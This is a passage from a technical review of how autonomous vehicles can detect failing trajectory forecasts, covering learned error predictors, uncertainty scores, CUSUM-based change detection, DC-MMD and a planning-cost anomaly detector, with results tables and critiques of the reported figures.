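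Part of the reason may be that the predictor receives no weather data. Its inputs are a map and the positions, speeds and accelerations of road users, so snow affects them only if people drive differently in it. The labels are also only a rough guide to danger. HiVT's average displacement error, weighted by the probability of each predicted path, was only about 20% higher on the shifted recordings (1.23 metres against 1.03), which suggests that many of them showed ordinary driving in a different place. A monitor that correctly raised no warning for a car following its lane in Tel Aviv would score worse on this test.

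### Modules that learn to predict the error

The most direct approach is to train a second network on the predictor's past mistakes. Shao, Li and Wang (2023), in *Self-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Safe Autonomous Driving*, did this in two stages. They trained a predictor in the usual way and froze it. They then trained a small extra module to estimate the distance between the forecast position ŝ_t and the actual position s_t at each future step:

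target: z_t = ‖s_t − ŝ_t‖

loss: L = (1/T) Σ |z_t − ẑ_t|

The module's estimate, ẑ_t, is the warning score. The module takes the predictor's internal features and the forecast path as input. The predictor stays frozen, so its forecasts do not change. Training both parts together instead made the forecasts slightly worse.

To score such a monitor without choosing an error threshold, researchers rank all forecasts from most to least suspicious, discard them in that order and track the average error of the rest. Suppose four forecasts have errors of 5, 1, 1 and 1 metres, an average of 2 metres. If the monitor ranks the bad one first, discarding it cuts the average to 1 metre. If it ranks a good one first, the average rises to 2.3 metres. With A as the area under the resulting curve,

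improvement score = (A_random − A_monitor) / (A_random − A_ideal)

so 0 means no better than discarding at random and 1 means a perfect ranking by true error.

Shao and colleagues trained on SinD, a set of 13,248 drone-recorded tracks from one junction with traffic lights in China, and tested on further recordings from that junction and on one in Bulgaria. The forecasts covered three seconds. These are the improvement scores for average displacement error:

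| Method | Same junction | Bulgarian junction | Parameters | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across manoeuvres | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.57 million | 24 ms |
| Dropout, 5 passes | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.50 million | 37 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 models | 0.89 | 0.74 | 2.48 million | 37 ms |
| Autoencoder | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.62 million | 11 ms |
| Learned error module | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.62 million | 11 ms |

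The autoencoder rebuilds the past track from the predictor's features, and a poor reconstruction serves as a warning. The learned module did better than every alternative, but its performance also dropped at the unfamiliar junction. This is expected, since it can only learn from the kinds of mistake in its training data. The module scored lower for pedestrians (0.80) than for small vehicles (0.92), which is a concern because misjudging pedestrians can do the most harm.

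This module needs access to the predictor's internal features. A carmaker that buys its predictor from a supplier may not have that access, so Shao, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *When Is It Likely to Fail?*, designed monitors for "black-box" predictors. They compared anomaly detection, classical machine learning, deep learning and combinations of several monitors. Deep learning worked best, in particular a small network that, like the earlier module, estimates the forecast error and uses that estimate as its score. Its improvement scores were 0.81 for average error and 0.79 for final error, higher than those of earlier methods that used the predictor's internals. A monitor may therefore lose little performance without access to those internals. In a note to practitioners, however, they say that using the monitor's results in automated systems needs further testing.

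### A failure-detection study with three predictors

The failure-detection study by Shao and colleagues, which supplied the entropy formulas, is the broadest test of uncertainty scores among these works. It used three predictors. GRIP+++ first chooses a manoeuvre (straight on, left, right or stop) and then forecasts a path for it. Trajectron++ samples many possible paths from a learned distribution. PGP follows possible routes through a graph of the lanes, samples different speeds and groups the resulting paths into clusters. Shao and colleagues trained GRIP+++ on SinD and tested it on SinD and on two other junctions from the INTERACTION dataset, one in Bulgaria and one in the United States. They ran the other two predictors on nuScenes. Each ensemble had five models.

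For manoeuvres, failure meant choosing the wrong one. The researchers labelled the true manoeuvre afterwards by applying thresholds to the changes in each road user's position, speed and heading every half second. For paths, they set no failure threshold and used the improvement score instead.

The scores caught wrong manoeuvres well on the home junction. These are the AUROC values for the GRIP+++ ensemble:

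| Score | SinD | Bulgaria | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | 0.911 | 0.914 | 0.792 |
| Data entropy | 0.903 | 0.915 | 0.793 |
| Mutual information | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.752 |
| Low top probability | 0.918 | 0.912 | 0.793 |

The simplest score flags a forecast when its most likely manoeuvre has a low probability, and it did as well as any other score. Single models from the ensemble reached about 0.87 on SinD. An evidential version reached 0.91 in one pass, but it chose manoeuvres less accurately, so the forecasts left after filtering were worse than the ensemble's.

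For the paths predicted by GRIP+++, the best measure was disagreement among the five models, with an improvement score of 0.81 for mean displacement error. Spread across manoeuvres scored 0.69, and the measures from the manoeuvre stage scored only about 0.47. The 0.81 somewhat overstates how well disagreement would work on the road, because the researchers measured it on paths for the manoeuvre that actually happened, which a car would not know in advance.

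The results for the other two predictors were far apart:

| Predictor | Error measured | One model | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | minADE | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Trajectron++ | minFDE | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| PGP | minADE | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| PGP | minFDE | 0.30 | 0.37 |

PGP led the nuScenes leaderboard on almost every measure when it came out, yet the spread of its predicted paths was only weakly related to their errors. Shao and colleagues suspect that the sampling and clustering steps are the cause. PGP is designed to spread its paths across different speeds and routes, so a wide spread may reflect that design rather than uncertainty about the scene. When they clustered the paths of all five models together, the scores hardly changed. They therefore call uncertainty "promising" but advise caution, because a score that works on one predictor can be nearly useless on another. Engineers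 need to design and test the score for the predictor they have.

### Uncertain but right, confident but wrong

At a junction where drivers are equally likely to take each route, uncertainty is high even when the forecast is good. The Trajectron++ results show some sign of this problem. The spread of one model's paths predicted their mean error very well, with an improvement score of 0.91, but predicted the error of the best path less well, with a score of 0.73. When paths fan out, most of them must be wrong, so the mean error rises even if the best path is close to the truth.

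The opposite case, in which a model is more confident where its forecasts are worse, is more dangerous. In Itkina and Kochenderfer's speed test, the unmodified CoverNet's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.241 for telling familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones, where 0.5 is chance. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar scene picked at random, CoverNet would be more confident about the unfamiliar one about three times out of four. Its final displacement error rose from 9.5 metres on familiar scenes to 13.6 metres on unfamiliar ones.

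Shao and colleagues found a milder version of this when they took GRIP+++ from the Chinese junction to the other two. Its accuracy fell at both, but its average uncertainty did not always rise:

| Test junction | Total entropy | Data entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SinD (familiar) | 0.318 | 0.250 | 0.068 |
| Bulgaria | 0.299 | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| United States | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.148 |

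In Bulgaria, the predictor made more mistakes than at the Chinese junction, but its total entropy was lower. An alarm threshold set at the Chinese junction would therefore tend to produce fewer alarms in Bulgaria, although more were needed. Total entropy still ranked the Bulgarian forecasts well against each other, with an AUROC of 0.914.

The usual response is to separate the two kinds of uncertainty and warn only when the epistemic kind is high. The table gives this some support, because mutual information rose at both new junctions. The evidential network also detected the faster traffic that CoverNet had failed on.

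But these methods do not cleanly separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In the roundabout test, the disagreement among five models, which is supposed to capture epistemic uncertainty, had an AUROC of 0.552. The ensemble's averaged confidence, which is supposed to capture aleatoric uncertainty, did much better at 0.786. Marvi and colleagues cite recent studies that found the two estimates strongly correlated. In their formulas, the epistemic part is the aleatoric part divided by ν, so the two rise together unless ν also changes. Their overall score is the sum of the two.

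A good measure of unfamiliarity may still miss bad forecasts. Itkina and Kochenderfer also checked whether their evidence score was higher when the network chose the correct path than when it chose a wrong one. On familiar scenes in the speed test, the AUROC for this comparison was 0.621, only slightly better than guessing, although the same network's AUROC for distinguishing familiar scenes from unfamiliar, faster traffic was 0.955.

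Wiederer and colleagues found the same split between two separate modules, the density model and a network they trained to predict the forecast error, much as Shao, Li and Wang had done. Converted to the improvement scale, the error predictor scored 0.88 on the full Shifts test set and the density model 0.28. For recognising unfamiliar recordings, the error predictor's AUROC was 52.3%, close to guessing, against 56.8% for the density model. They concluded that one score cannot be used both to predict error and to recognise unfamiliar scenes, and that a car should run both modules, but they did not say how a planner should use the two results.

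Predicting the error directly avoids having to infer it from uncertainty, but the junction problem can still arise, depending on which error the module learns to predict. If it learns to predict minADE, a junction with an accurate path for each turn has a low expected error and causes no alarm. Wiederer and colleagues used an error that averages over all the paths, so the same junction has a high expected error. Shao, Li and Wang's predictor gave only one path per road user, which is bound to be wrong about half the time at a junction with two equally likely turns. For most planners, minADE seems closest to what matters, but it ignores the probabilities the predictor assigns to the paths, so this holds only if those probabilities are sound.

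### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent result for recognising unfamiliar scenes comes from a different idea. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, test the predictor on something that has already happened. They split a road user's observed track into two halves and feed the first half to the predictor's frozen encoder. A new decoder, trained for this purpose, forecasts the second half. Since the car has already observed that half, it can compute the loss at once:

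L = −ln p(second half | first half)

The score is not the loss itself but the size of its gradient:

score = ‖∂L / ∂h‖

Here h is the set of values entering the decoder's last layer. The gradient measures how much those values would have to change to fit what the road user did. On Shifts, the score reached an AUROC of 71.0%. The density model reached 56.8%, and the single models and ensembles from robust imitative planning, a method that plans with several models, reached between 50.9% and 52.8%.

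De Vita and colleagues also removed all left turns, all right turns or all faster-than-median tracks from the Argoverse 1 training data and checked whether the monitor recognised them later:

| Removed from training | Best of three density and outlier methods | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 70.3% |
| Faster tracks | 70.8% | 79.2% |

On Shifts, the gain depended heavily on how the score was computed. The AUROC fell to 51.0% when the score was the loss instead of the gradient, and to 58.7% when the gradient covered all the decoder's parameters instead of only the last layer's. No theory predicted that the last layer would work so much better, so engineers should check this choice again on any new predictor. An AUROC of 71% means that the monitor wrongly ranks a familiar scene above an unfamiliar one in 29% of pairs, which is far too often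 for an alarm that makes a car brake. These tests measured unfamiliarity, not forecast error, except for a simulator experiment in which the score predicted a car's collisions one second ahead better than other self-supervised methods did.

Marvi and colleagues reported that evidential methods gave better uncertainty estimates than widely used alternatives on Argoverse 1 and 2, with little loss of accuracy. They and Wiederer and colleagues built on HiVT, a 2022 predictor that De Vita and colleagues also used for Argoverse, so it is hard to say which methods work well on the newest predictors. Ensembles had the weakest results on Shifts, where they were close to guessing, but they ranked errors well at the Chinese junction. Learned error predictors ranked errors best in both 2023 comparisons, and the black-box version should be the easiest to apply to a new model. Scores based on a predictor's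 own probabilities look the most fragile. PGP is one example of how they can fail, and the DONUT experiments described earlier showed that winner-takes-all training, a common method, can make those probabilities unsound.

All these methods judge one forecast at a time, whereas Guo and Su track how errors build up over successive forecasts.

### One pass or several

Ensembles and dropout both multiply the computing needed for a forecast. Five models take five times as much computing as one unless they share parts. Dropout uses less memory than an ensemble but is no faster, and Shao, Li and Wang's table lists 37 milliseconds for both. *ELLIPSE* (2026), a paper on waypoints for robots, calls the delay from several passes prohibitive for real-time use.

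Whether the forecasts arrive fast enough depends on the predictor. A car that replans ten times a second has 100 milliseconds per cycle, so 37 milliseconds is fast enough, but that figure is for a predictor with half a million parameters. CoverNet is much larger, and on Itkina and Kochenderfer's graphics card it ran 4.6 times a second, which is too slow for that rate. The five-model ensemble ran only 0.92 times a second. At 50 km/h, a car would travel about 15 metres before the ensemble finished one forecast. A manufacturer could run the five models in parallel on more hardware, which would reduce the delay but not the cost or power consumption.

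Modules that reuse the predictor's features add far less running time than extra models do. Wiederer and colleagues' density model and error predictor together added 0.14 milliseconds, or 5%, while going from one model to five added 400%.

Methods that need only one pass can still be slow. Itkina and Kochenderfer's three-part evidential network evaluates 192 separate density models in its single pass, one for each combination of 64 paths and three parts. It ran 0.80 times a second, slightly slower than the ensemble of five. A version with one part instead of three ran 1.79 times a second and recognised the faster traffic almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.919.

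## Warnings from errors that accumulate over time

Once other road users have moved, a monitor can measure how wrong the forecasts about them were. A single large error is weak evidence of a fault, because drivers sometimes do things that even a good predictor would miss. A run of unusually large errors suggests that conditions have changed, for example because snow has fallen or the car has reached a type of junction that was missing from the training data. Monitors based on change detection add up this evidence over many forecasts and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold. They need only the errors, so they work with any predictor, including one whose internal features the carmaker cannot see.

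### The CUSUM rule

Suppose forecast errors follow a probability distribution f until some unknown moment and a different distribution g afterwards. The aim is to detect the switch quickly without too many false alarms. The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control.

For each new error e, the monitor computes a log-likelihood ratio:

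ℓ = ln (g(e) / f(e))

This is positive if the error is more typical of g and negative if it is more typical of f. If the change happened at step k, the total evidence for it by step t is ℓ_k + … + ℓ_t. Nobody knows k, so the monitor uses whichever starting point gives the largest total. It does not have to try them all. The best total at step t is the best total at the previous step plus the new ratio, or zero if that sum is negative, in which case the errors so far give no reason to suspect a change. This gives the CUSUM rule:

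S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ℓ_t), with S_0 = 0

The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold b. Without the floor at zero, S would keep falling during a long uneventful drive, and new evidence would first have to bring it back up to zero.

For example, suppose that errors have a mean of 1 metre before the change and 2 metres after it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and a Gaussian distribution in both cases. Then

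ℓ = [(e − 1)² − (e − 2)²] / (2 × 0.5²) = 4 × (e − 1.5)

so any error above 1.5 metres counts as evidence of a change.

| Step | Error | ℓ | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 m | −1.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 m | −2.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 m | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.1 m | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1.9 m | 1.6 | 5.2 |

With a threshold of 5, the alarm goes off at the fifth step, although none of the three large errors would have triggered it alone.

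### Detection delay and false alarms

The mean time to false alarm is the average number of steps before the monitor raises an alarm when no change ever happens. The worst-case detection delay is the average number of steps from the change to the alarm, assuming the least favourable moment for the change and the least favourable errors before it. For CUSUM, the least favourable case is a change that happens when S is zero, because any higher value would already be closer to the alarm threshold.

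After the change, S rises at an average rate equal to the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(g‖f), a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For two Gaussians with the same spread, it is the squared difference in means divided by twice the variance. In the example, this is 1² / (2 × 0.5²) = 2 per step. The theory then gives

mean time to false alarm ≥ e^b

detection delay ≈ b / D(g‖f)

For the example, the two formulas give these figures:

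| Threshold b | Mean time to false alarm, at least | At ten errors a second | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 steps | 15 seconds | 2.5 steps |
| 7 | 1,097 steps | 1.8 minutes | 3.5 steps |
| 10.5 | 36,316 steps | 1 hour | 5.3 steps |

The method's main attraction is that raising the threshold makes false alarms much rarer and adds little delay. But smaller changes take longer to detect. If the mean error rose from 1 metre to only 1.2 metres, D would be 0.08, and a threshold of 7 would take about 88 steps to reach.

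No rule with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM, provided that f and g are known and successive errors are independent. But forecast errors are not independent. If a predictor looks 3 seconds ahead and makes a new forecast every half second, two successive forecasts share five of their six future moments. One surprising lane change can therefore raise several errors in a row, and CUSUM adds each one as if it were independent evidence. False alarms may then be more frequent than the formula implies.

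### The first CUSUM monitor for trajectory prediction

Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) applied CUSUM to the errors of two predictors, GRIP++ and FQA, which each output one path per road user. They used 2,500 test scenes from each of ApolloScape, NGSIM and nuScenes, and created unfamiliar scenes by slightly altering the recorded paths. Their paper, *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, appeared in *ACM Transactions on Cyber-Physical Systems* in March 2026.

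A carmaker can estimate f from ordinary driving, but it rarely knows g, because it does not know what will go wrong. The researchers therefore tested versions of CUSUM with different amounts of information. They set every method to the same mean time to false alarm and measured the delay for GRIP++ on ApolloScape:

| Method | Information about the errors | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Full distributions before and after | 3 steps |
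| CUSUM | Full distribution before, mean and variance after | 5 steps |
| CUSUM | Mean and variance before and after | 8 steps |
| Z-score | Recent errors only | 15 steps |
| Chi-square | Full distributions, compared over a window | 50 steps |

The Z-score method compares each new error with a moving average of recent errors. It is a weak baseline here because the average soon includes the larger errors, which then stop looking unusual.

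An approximate g works as long as the average log-likelihood ratio stays negative before the change and positive after it. In one test with FQA on ApolloScape, S would have risen by 0.20 per step with full information, and replacing g with a single Gaussian reduced this to 0.16. Elsewhere in the paper, the full-information figure for the same predictor, dataset and error measure is 1.01. The predicted delay is inversely proportional to this figure, so the two values imply delays that differ by a factor of five.

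When nothing at all is known about g, Guo and colleagues assume that the errors keep the same distribution but move up by at least some amount κ. They replace g(e) with f(e − κ). For Gaussian errors and a true increase of η, S then rises on average by

κ × (η − κ/2) / σ²

per step, where σ is the standard deviation. This is positive only if κ is less than twice the true increase, so it is safer to choose κ too small than too large. Their experiment agrees. With a true increase of 2.5, the monitor worked with κ = 1 and failed with κ = 5 and κ = 10. They also prove that, as the permitted false-alarm rate approaches zero, this version has the best possible worst-case delay over all increases of κ or more.

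### Separate standards for easy and hard traffic

A single f treats all ordinary driving alike. Guo and Su (2025) give the example of a car that leaves a crowded city centre for the motorway. Errors are large in the city even when nothing is wrong, so a threshold that suits one part of the trip will not suit the other. They found two groups of errors, or modes, in all three datasets. The high-error mode made up 6% of errors with GRIP++ on NGSIM's motorways, 33% with GRIP++ on nuScenes and 42% with FQA on ApolloScape. The number of road users, their speeds and the look of the scene hardly differed between modes, so the monitor has to infer the mode from the errors.

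Their method, Mode-Aware CUSUM, repeats four operations for each new error:

1. It assigns the error to the mode m with the larger value of π_m f_m(e), where π_m is the mode's share of ordinary errors and f_m its distribution.
2. It computes ℓ = ln (g(e) / f_m(e)) and adds it to a CUSUM total kept for that mode.
3. It updates the mode's threshold from the spread of its last 50 errors, and smooths the result to avoid sudden jumps.
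4. It raises an alarm if the total has reached the threshold, then resets both totals to zero.

The threshold before smoothing is

h = (2 / d²) × ln ((1 − β) / α), where d = r × (recent standard deviation)

Here α and β are target rates for false alarms and missed shifts, and r is a tuning value. The formula is odd because the logarithm alone is already a threshold for S, and dividing it by the average rise per step normally gives the number of steps needed to reach that threshold. The formula also lowers the threshold when errors become more variable, and doubling their spread cuts it to a quarter. The wider distribution f_m of the high-error mode partly offsets this, because each large error then adds less to the total.

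A monitor that chooses the mode from the error itself can also miss an unfamiliar scene. If a car on an easy road enters such a scene and its forecast errors jump, the monitor may assign them to the high-error mode, where they look fairly normal.

Even so, the method did better than a single CUSUM in Guo and Su's tests. The table includes the density method of Wiederer and colleagues from the previous section, and NLL, a simpler likelihood score. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) is the average precision (the share of alarms that are real) across levels of recall (the share of shifts caught).

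| Method | AUROC, GRIP++ | AUPR, GRIP++ | AUROC, FQA | AUPR, FQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.48 | 0.008 | 0.53 | 0.018 |
| Density method | 0.78 | 0.031 | 0.81 | 0.037 |
| Single CUSUM | 0.87 | 0.053 | 0.89 | 0.076 |
| Mode-Aware CUSUM | 0.93 | 0.111 | 0.95 | 0.195 |

For GRIP++, an AUPR of 0.111 means that about eight in nine alarms were false, averaged over recall levels. The AUPR was this low despite an AUROC of 0.93 because real shifts were rare. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of shifted cases, and NLL, which was close to random, scored 0.008. That suggests that fewer than one case in a hundred was shifted. Shifts should be rare on the road too, so the AUPR is the better guide to how reliable a planner would find the alarms.

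Guo and Su also simulated 5,000 sequences of 3,000 errors for each of several patterns of switching between modes. When each mode tended to last for a while, the delay fell from 18.7 steps with a single CUSUM to 11.2 with Mode-Aware CUSUM. When the mode never changed, it fell only from 12.3 to 11.8. When the mode switched at random at every step, it fell from 13.8 to 12.9, a 6.5% improvement, although the paper gives 14.6%. Mode-Aware CUSUM took little extra time, at 5.1 milliseconds compared with 4.3 for a single CUSUM and 38.7 for an ensemble.

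### Comparing pairs of errors

Sometimes a shift changes the order of the errors more than their size. Suppose that errors normally come in long runs, such as 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 metres, and then start to alternate, as in 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3. The average and spread stay the same, so a monitor that checks each error separately will miss the change. A monitor that checks pairs of successive errors can detect it, because (1, 3) and (3, 1) have become much more common.

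Guo and Su's 2026 method, DC-MMD (data-driven cumulative maximum mean discrepancy), compares such pairs with pairs from ordinary driving. It models the errors with a hidden Markov model that has a low-error and a high-error state. At each step, the model stays in its state or switches, with fixed probabilities, and then draws an error from the current state's distribution. The method does not need a description of the errors after a shift.

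To compare two sets of pairs, it uses a similarity function, or kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²))

With Guo and Su's setting of σ = 0.8, identical pairs have a similarity of 1, pairs 0.8 apart have 0.61 and pairs 2 apart have 0.04. The squared distance between the recent pairs and the reference pairs is

D² = average similarity among recent pairs + average similarity among reference pairs − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

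If both sets come from the same distribution, D is close to zero. The monitor collects 50 errors, which form 49 pairs, computes D and updates a running total:

W = max(0, W + D − ζ)

The offset ζ allows for random variation, and an alarm goes off when W exceeds b. For example, suppose ζ is 0.05, b is 0.5, and four consecutive blocks have distances of 0.04, 0.06, 0.35 and 0.40. W after each block is 0, 0.01, 0.31 and 0.66, so the alarm goes off at the end of the fourth block, 200 errors after the start.

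DC-MMD's AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.93 across the three datasets. At the threshold that caught 95% of the shifts, its false-positive rate was between 24% and 39%, far too high to justify hard braking. It had the shortest delays when Guo and Su compared it with earlier monitors, including when the errors had more extreme values than a Gaussian allows:

| Method | Delay, Gaussian errors | Delay, more extreme errors |
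|---|---|---|
| DC-MMD | 17.5 steps | 20.7 steps |
| Mode-Aware CUSUM | 26.9 steps | 34.4 steps |
| The 2024 CUSUM monitor | 36.2 steps | 47.0 steps |
| Classical CUSUM | 41.4 steps | 62.9 steps |

Its advantage disappeared in a test where the monitors had no information about the errors after the shift. The simple version of CUSUM, with an assumed increase κ, took 16.4 steps to detect the shift, and DC-MMD took 16.7. Guo and Su point out that the simple version depends on a suitable κ, but it may be enough for a carmaker that can estimate the smallest increase worth detecting.

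### What the guarantees cover

The guarantees for DC-MMD come from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models*, who developed the underlying method and tested it on faults in power systems. In Guo and Su's version, with blocks of m errors,

delay ≤ m b / (√d − √a)² + m √d / (√d − √a)

mean time to false alarm ≥ m × e^(qb)

Here d is the true distance between shifted and ordinary pairs minus ζ, a is an allowance for random variation within a block, and q is a positive constant. As with CUSUM, the false-alarm time grows exponentially with b, and the delay grows in proportion to b. The proof assumes the process settles into a stable long-run pattern before and after the shift and that the shift is large enough for d to exceed a.

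The delay bound is loose. The allowance a is at least √(2/(m − 1)), or 0.20 for blocks of 50. If the shifted pairs were 0.65 from the reference, with ζ = 0.05 and b = 0.5, the bound would be about 356 steps.

The false-alarm guarantee does not seem to cover the settings in the experiments. Zhang, Sun and colleagues require the offset to exceed 2a, which is at least 0.40 for blocks of 50. Guo and Su use a fixed reference, which removes one source of variation, but by the same argument they would still need an offset above 0.20. They set it to 0.05, the average distance for ordinary blocks. D − ζ therefore averages zero in ordinary driving, so W has no downward trend and can reach the threshold by chance.

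Guo and Su refer readers to the 2026 paper for formal guarantees for Mode-Aware CUSUM under mode switching, but that paper's theorems on delay and false alarms are about DC-MMD.

### Checking the units

DC-MMD's reported worst-case delay of 17.5 steps does not fit its algorithm, which makes a decision only at the end of each block of 50 errors. A shift that starts at the beginning of a block cannot trigger an alarm until about 50 steps later. Even if shifts started at random moments and the monitor caught every one by the end of the same block, the delay would average about 25 steps. A note on computing costs mentions sliding-window updates, which might explain the discrepancy. A monitor that recalculated the distance at every step, using the latest 50 errors, could react sooner, but the theorems were proved for separate blocks.

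The mean time to false alarm in the same comparison is "≈ 2", with no unit. It cannot be two steps, because the monitor would then raise alarms sooner without a shift than with one. Guo and Su's 2025 paper gives false-alarm times as base-10 logarithms, so 2 could mean 100 steps. It would also mean 100 steps if the unit were blocks of 50 steps. At two steps a second, the car would then have a false alarm every 50 seconds on average.

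Mode-Aware CUSUM has a similar problem. In the simulations with lasting modes, its mean time to false alarm was 10^3.35, or about 2,240 steps. In another test, its false-alarm rate was about 0.035. The paper defines this rate as one divided by the mean time to false alarm, which would mean one false alarm every 29 steps. At two steps a second, a planner would get a false alarm about every 19 minutes in the first case and every 15 seconds in the second, though the 0.035 may instead be a share of cases. These monitors also follow one road user at a time, so a car that ran ten of them would have about ten times as many false alarms.

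### Perturbed paths as test data

To measure a delay, researchers need to know exactly when the shift began. Real recordings seldom have a clear starting point, so all three monitors were tested on recordings altered with a method from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*. The method was designed as an attack in which a hostile driver follows a path that misleads the self-driving car's predictor.

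The software starts with a small random change to a vehicle's recorded positions and adjusts it, in up to 100 rounds, to make the forecast as wrong as possible. No position may move more than 1 metre, which keeps a 1.7-metre-wide car driving in the centre of a 3.7-metre-wide lane within that lane. Speed, acceleration and the rate at which acceleration changes must also stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. If a change breaks any of these limits, the software scales it down until it complies.

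Such small changes raised forecast errors by about 150%, and 62% of the attacks moved the forecast by more than half a lane width on average. In one scenario, another car drives straight but the predictor forecasts a lane change, so the self-driving car brakes unnecessarily.

Guo and Su treat the altered paths as a stand-in for real hazards, such as snow, sensor failures and emergency vehicles cutting in. This is doubtful because the software chooses each change to maximise forecast error, the quantity the monitors measure, and real hazards do not arise that way. The change also starts at full strength, while real conditions may worsen gradually. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also found that the altered paths speed up and slow down unusually often. Smoothing the paths and training on altered ones reduced the errors under attack by 28%, so a tracker that smooths its measurements might remove part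 of the shift before the predictor received it.

*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) describes an alternative that alters a vehicle's control actions and computes its path from a simple motion model, so a real vehicle could follow it. The changes are still chosen to mislead the predictor.

In the DC-MMD tests, the altered paths raised the average error by 148%. Natural shifts can be much smaller, like the 20% rise in HiVT's error on the Shifts dataset. In the simple Gaussian model, the detection delay is inversely proportional to the square of the increase in error, so a 20% rise would take around 50 times as long to detect as a 148% rise.

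The size of the artificial shift also varied between the three papers, as did the ordinary errors of the same predictor. These are the average displacement errors for GRIP++ on NGSIM:

| Tests of | Ordinary paths | Altered paths | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first CUSUM monitor | 4.35 m | 7.89 m | 81% |
| Mode-Aware CUSUM | 7.29 m | 9.24 m | 27% |
| DC-MMD | 0.73 m | 1.82 m | 149% |

The ordinary error differs by a factor of ten between papers, perhaps because they use different units or process the data differently. Whatever the cause, only comparisons within the same paper are informative.

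### Waiting for the future

The reported delays also leave out the wait for the end of the horizon, when the average displacement error becomes known. Zhang, Hu and colleagues list the sampling rates and horizons for the three datasets, from which the waiting times follow:

| Dataset | Steps per second | Wait to score a forecast | Time to fill a 50-step block |
|---|---|---|---|
| ApolloScape | 2 | 3 seconds | 25 seconds |
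| nuScenes | 2 | 6 seconds | 25 seconds |
| NGSIM | 5 | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |

In one ApolloScape run, Guo and colleagues introduced a shift at step 490, and CUSUM raised the alarm at step 504. If the steps are half a second apart, the delay was 7 seconds, plus 3 more to score the last forecast. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 140 metres in those 10 seconds. A full DC-MMD block on the same data would take 28 seconds, or about 390 metres.

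The computation in Mode-Aware CUSUM adds only one time step to the detection delay, as Guo and Su write, but the monitor must also wait for the errors it uses. A carmaker could shorten this wait by scoring only the first half second of each forecast. But early errors are usually small, so shifted driving may be harder to distinguish from ordinary driving, and the monitor would need a separate f and g for these errors. The three papers used errors over the full horizon.

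The wait limits what these monitors can do in a sudden emergency. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software made its first forecast about the pedestrian 5.2 seconds before impact. With a 3-second horizon, a monitor could not have fully scored that forecast until 2.2 seconds before impact, and CUSUM usually needs several errors before it raises an alarm. The method is better suited to lasting problems, such as a failing sensor, bad weather or a city where people drive differently, because an alarm after ten seconds can still protect the car for the rest of the trip.

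Displacement error also doesn't measure harm. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) found that research on robustness mostly relies on ADE and FDE, and considered these measures insufficient to show how an attack would affect the self-driving car. CUSUM has the same weakness because it adds up these errors. In the earlier example of two cars driving side by side, the average displacement error was 2 metres whichever way the other car moved. With the distributions from the worked example, either movement adds 4 × (2 − 1.5) = 2 to S, although only one ends in a collision.

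## Alarms based on planning cost

At the Conference on Robot Learning in December 2022, Farid and colleagues presented a monitor that distinguishes those two movements by comparing planning costs instead of distances. A car raises the cost of the ego vehicle's path if it drifts towards the ego vehicle, but not if it drifts away. The monitor raises an alarm when the actual cost is higher than nearly all the costs that the forecast implied.

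### How the detector works

The detector needs a predictor that can produce many random futures for the same scene. It then works in four steps:

1. It draws M possible futures for the surrounding road users from the predictor.
2. It computes the planning cost in each future and sorts the M costs from lowest to highest.
3. Once the other road users have moved, it computes the observed cost, c, from what they really did.
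4. It raises an alarm if c is at least as high as the sampled cost at a chosen rank, r.

In the earlier example of two cars driving side by side, ten sampled futures might give costs of 2.0, 2.1, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6, 2.7, 3.0 and 3.4. If the other car moves towards the ego vehicle, the observed cost might be 9.0, which is above all ten, so the alarm goes off. If it moves away, the cost might be 1.8, and there is no alarm.

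The detector is looking for what Farid and colleagues call a p-quantile anomaly, which is an observed cost in the top share p of the costs the predictor implied. Let C be the cost in a random future drawn from the predictor, and let

q = Pr(C ≥ c).

The observed cost is a p-quantile anomaly if q ≤ p. With p = 0.05, this means the predictor gave at most a 5% chance of a cost that high. The detector has only M samples, so it cannot calculate q exactly and uses the rank of c among those samples as a guide.

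### The bounds and why they sum to 1

Because the detector relies on a finite sample, it can make two kinds of mistake. It may raise an alarm for a cost that is not in the top 5% (a false positive), or fail to raise one for a cost that is (a false negative). Farid and colleagues prove limits on the probability of each mistake using the mathematics of biased coin tosses.

Each sampled cost exceeds the observed cost with probability q, independently of the others. An alarm at rank r means that at most M − r samples exceeded it. The probability of an alarm is therefore a binomial sum:

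A(q) = Σ (M choose j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(M−j), for j from 0 to M − r

This probability falls as q rises, because more samples then tend to exceed the observed cost. If the cost is not an anomaly, q is greater than p, so the alarm probability is below A(p). If it is an anomaly, q is at most p, so the alarm probability is at least A(p). This gives

false-positive rate ≤ A(p)

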